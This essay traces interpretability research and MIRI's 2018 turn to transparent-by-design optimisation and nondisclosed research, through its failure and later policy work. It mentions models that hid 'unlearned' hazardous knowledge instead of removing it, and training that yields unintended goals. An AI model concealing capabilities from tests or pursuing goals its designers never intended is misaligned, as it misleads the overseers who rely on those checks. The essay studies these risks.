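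Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested similar claims on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time, although it only had to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text, which is fairly easy. They also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

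The replacement experiment is a small version of Filan's faithfulness requirement, but he wanted to replace every part of a network and get nearly the same network back. A description of what each neuron does is also not an algorithm, because it doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce the network's output. Still, the use of AI agents undermines Shah's estimate, which assumed that people would do the work at $250,000 a year. Developers may soon be able to afford far more inspection, but they will have to decide how much to trust the agents that do it.

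Even a partial inspection of a model can show that a test result is misleading. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to study models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models did worse on questions about the subject, as intended, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

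## MIRI seeks transparent designs and stops publishing, 2018

In November 2018, five months after Filan proposed explaining trained neural networks, MIRI published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote the update with colleagues and signed it. It announced that MIRI was looking for an alternative to the way people build neural networks, one whose designs would be easier to understand, and that MIRI would stop publishing most of its research.

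### A different way to search

MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores best on some measure. An AI is alignable if its designers can make it pursue the goals they intend.

Neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight over and over by the rule

new weight = old weight − η × slope

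The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. Researchers understand this rule very well, but gradient descent will settle on any weights that reduce the error, whether or not a person could understand what those weights do. A transparent replacement would therefore need both a clear rule and a way to find solutions that its builders could understand.

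Soares hoped for a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but did not expect it to be as fast or as easy to use. He wrote that MIRI's algorithms would not distinguish cat pictures from other pictures "anytime soon".

A second aim was to find parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition", without going back to good old-fashioned AI, which programmers build from hand-written logical rules. People do many things, such as recognising a face, that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Soares wanted to keep this less verbal kind of processing in a system whose thinking people could still recognise as thinking. He gave no example, so it is hard to picture what MIRI had in mind.

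One clue is that MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language in which a function's type (the kinds of thing it takes and returns) can reveal a lot about what it does. Suppose a function must accept a value of any type and return a value of the same type. No operation can alter or create values of every possible type, so a programmer can tell from the type alone that the function, if it returns anything, returns the value it received. Soares wrote that all the new approaches used abstractions to help researchers reason about the systems they built.

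Designing a system to be transparent is different from inspecting a finished network. An engineer who writes a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit as F = 1.8C + 32 knows that it is right at every temperature. A network trained to do the same conversion on temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees may be just as accurate in that range, but somebody would have to study its weights or test it to find out what it does at 500. Filan started with systems like the network, while MIRI wanted something closer to the formula. Unlike the formula, though, MIRI's method would have to find solutions that nobody had written down in advance.

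### Why MIRI gave up on reading the networks of 2018

Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made great progress on making such systems robust. He argued that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they pursue things that only used to go along with that, which is why they enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly produce an AI with goals that merely accompanied the intended one in training, like the robot that headed for green doors instead of exits.

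Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and Soares feared that AI companies could likewise reach human-level intelligence without understanding what they were building. He admitted that he couldn't state the problem precisely. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, poses no danger of taking over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the danger begins when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the real world means, since ancient people did it well while knowing nothing of physics.

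MIRI called its work on such questions "deconfusion", which Soares described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, as a child he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but later mathematicians developed clear concepts that any student can now learn.

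Trained networks were therefore opaque to MIRI both because people could not read them and because people lacked the concepts to know what to look for. Interpretability helps mainly with the first problem. Filan hoped that theory like MIRI's would help with the second, so interpretability research and MIRI's programme could have supported each other.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect that training can produce unintended goals, but it doesn't show that inspectors could never find them. Soares's prediction rested more on MIRI's judgement than on an argument about the limits of inspection, and the partial successes of interpretability since then make it less certain. Still, nobody has used interpretability tools to establish what an AI much smarter than its inspectors is trying to do.

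### Two old ideas, one of them safe to share

Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the organisation unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Bostrom had judged that sharing safety techniques is good if it reveals little else. But MIRI couldn't tell in advance how much an insight would reveal. Soares explained this problem with two ideas from mathematics and computing.

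One was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the errors can build up. A machine that keeps three decimal places stores one third as 0.333, so adding three thirds gives 0.999. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound instead:

[0.333, 0.334] + [0.333, 0.334] + [0.333, 0.334] = [0.999, 1.002]

The true answer, 1, is certain to lie between the bounds. Computing the bounds takes more work than ordinary arithmetic, so the only reason to do it is to know how large the error could be. The method's inventor could publish it without any risk of helping someone build a faster computer or a more powerful AI.

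Probability theory was the other. Nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that do. Suppose a classifier gives the correct labels of n pictures the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If the pictures are independent, the probability of getting them all right is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing the sum of −log(p) over all the pictures. This is a standard training objective for both image classifiers and language models.

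If a theory of understandable optimisation turned out like interval arithmetic, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible. If it turned out more like probability theory, other people might use it to build AI that was more powerful but no safer. MIRI could always publish a withheld result later but could not take back a published one, so it made sense to wait while there was doubt. Soares acknowledged that waiting gives others less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort rediscovering it.

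The danger also depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's theories would have little time to speed it up. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

His other reasons were about getting more done. Researchers had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely on retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's current work to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

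This is somewhat at odds with the fear of helping AI developers, since notes too confused to help safety researchers are unlikely to help anyone else. Soares partly conceded this, writing that some of MIRI's worries had seemed "paranoid or silly upon reflection", but that researchers still gained from putting off such worries until they wanted to share an idea outside MIRI. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled in the update that MIRI had anxiously checked whether it was dangerous to release logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, even though the work involved no practical engineering. The policy seems to have helped researchers think freely at least as much as it prevented harm from their ideas.

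### What secrecy would cost

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get useful criticism from outside, and to persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. It would do less to speed up other people's safety research. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing others down, but it expected to face the other drawbacks more or less in full. It still thought the policy would speed up its own research overall.

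Readers discussed the policy in the LessWrong comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), which linked to the update. Ben Pace thought secrecy made sense for researchers who needed to concentrate, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the value of three years working in isolation. But Pace considered secrecy "a very bad strategy" for building a field. Another reader recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give someone ideas for an attack.

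Donald Hobson raised a drawback that Soares had not listed separately. He said that many of the people who would eventually solve these problems were not yet researchers, and that some were reading MIRI's work to find out whether they could contribute. He suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI was confident they were safe. A reader planning a dissertation on related questions feared spending years working towards insights MIRI already had.

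John Maxwell preferred to have several safety teams. The example was an engineering practice at NASA, in which three teams write the same software separately and the spacecraft follows the majority. If each program has a 10% chance of being wrong about some decision, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Secrecy might help a little here, because teams that never read each other's work are less likely to copy each other's mistakes. But somebody has to compare the results, and Maxwell also wanted the teams to combine the best parts of their approaches, which they can't do if one team keeps its approach private.

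Maxwell also thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. Most machine learning researchers use the word for finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. The warning seems fair, because MIRI mainly feared that gradient descent, which optimizes in the first sense, would produce a network that optimizes in the second.

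Charlie Steiner doubted the aim of designing for transparency, arguing that a model that recognises cats has to be very complicated, whatever method produces it. Developers might divide it into small, reusable units that a person could grasp, with few connections between them, but Steiner suspected that people still wouldn't understand the whole. Steiner also wasn't sure what "designed for transparency and alignability" was supposed to mean in practice. Answering these doubts would have required technical details that MIRI had decided not to release.

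### Understanding that nobody else can check

MIRI's requests for transparent designs and for secrecy are compatible, since engineers can understand a design and still keep it secret. Soares also distinguished the two, using "transparency" for the design and "disclosure" and "sharing" for publication.

People can believe they understand something when they don't. Bostrom had warned that developers easily fool themselves about safety and that outsiders might correct them. Soares's own account of deconfusion also gives a reason to consult outsiders, since in his view a good concept can pass from one person to another. Students, for example, now learn to think clearly about infinity. An idea that seems clear only to the people who had it may still be an intuition like Faraday's. Explaining it to sceptical strangers is one of the better ways to find out, and MIRI had chosen to put that off.

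New staff could provide some of this check, and MIRI left open the option of sharing findings with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams. A review by one of those teams would have carried far less risk than publication and still tested whether a design was legible, though the public would have had to trust the reviewers.

The secrecy soon made MIRI's progress harder for outsiders to judge. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older theoretical research, had publicly predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in five areas. In its review of that year, MIRI reported that its published work fell short of the prediction in three areas and matched it in two. But it warned that these scores were a poor guide to its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not predict what it would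 disclose. It described progress on the secret research as "steady and significant" but considerably slower than it would have liked.

MIRI still published some of its thinking about the danger. In the same review, it announced *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own. Other researchers could therefore examine and criticise MIRI's account of what was wrong with neural networks, but not the alternative it was working on.

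The loss of donors was less serious than MIRI had feared. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that it received about $6.4 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. MIRI felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

### "Largely failed"

It also skipped the fundraiser because its plans had not worked out. Soares wrote in the same update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new projects. MIRI's separate theoretical work continued, and part of it remained public.

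Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. The answer matters to anyone else who wants to build legible AI, because another team should try again if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. The update contains no technical details that would help outsiders decide which explanation is right. Soares had foreseen that others might repeat MIRI's discoveries because of its secrecy, which can also lead them to repeat its mistakes.

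The failure is consistent with Steiner's doubts but doesn't confirm them. A small organisation worked for about four years on a problem it had described as speculative from the start. Its failure is modest evidence that a legible replacement for gradient descent is hard to find, and almost no evidence that one is impossible.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and politicians and the public had been surprisingly willing to listen to warnings about extinction. By then Soares and Yudkowsky thought humans should not try to align superhuman AI without first finding ways to enhance their own mental abilities.

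### MIRI's position now

MIRI (2025) describes its recent work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence, whereas in 2018 it had insisted that its research was not outreach. According to the forum post *rcc's Shortform* (2026), MIRI launched a public campaign in November 2026 that includes a video for cinemas. The post's author doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject.

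MIRI's view of current AI has hardened. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's staff wrote that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe would be the most likely outcome. In 2018 it had hoped to offer developers a more understandable way to build AI, and now it wants governments to stop them from building superhuman AI the current way. The failure of its own project helps explain this change, but MIRI's failure to replace neural networks isn't evidence that people can't make them safe.

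*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes instead that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe applications. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research. The restriction on research is consistent with MIRI's old fear that some ideas are dangerous to develop in the open.

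Such a treaty would also require far more openness about AI development than MIRI itself practised. Countries would need to verify that others were keeping their promises, and MIRI notes that knowing where AI chips are and how people use them would help.
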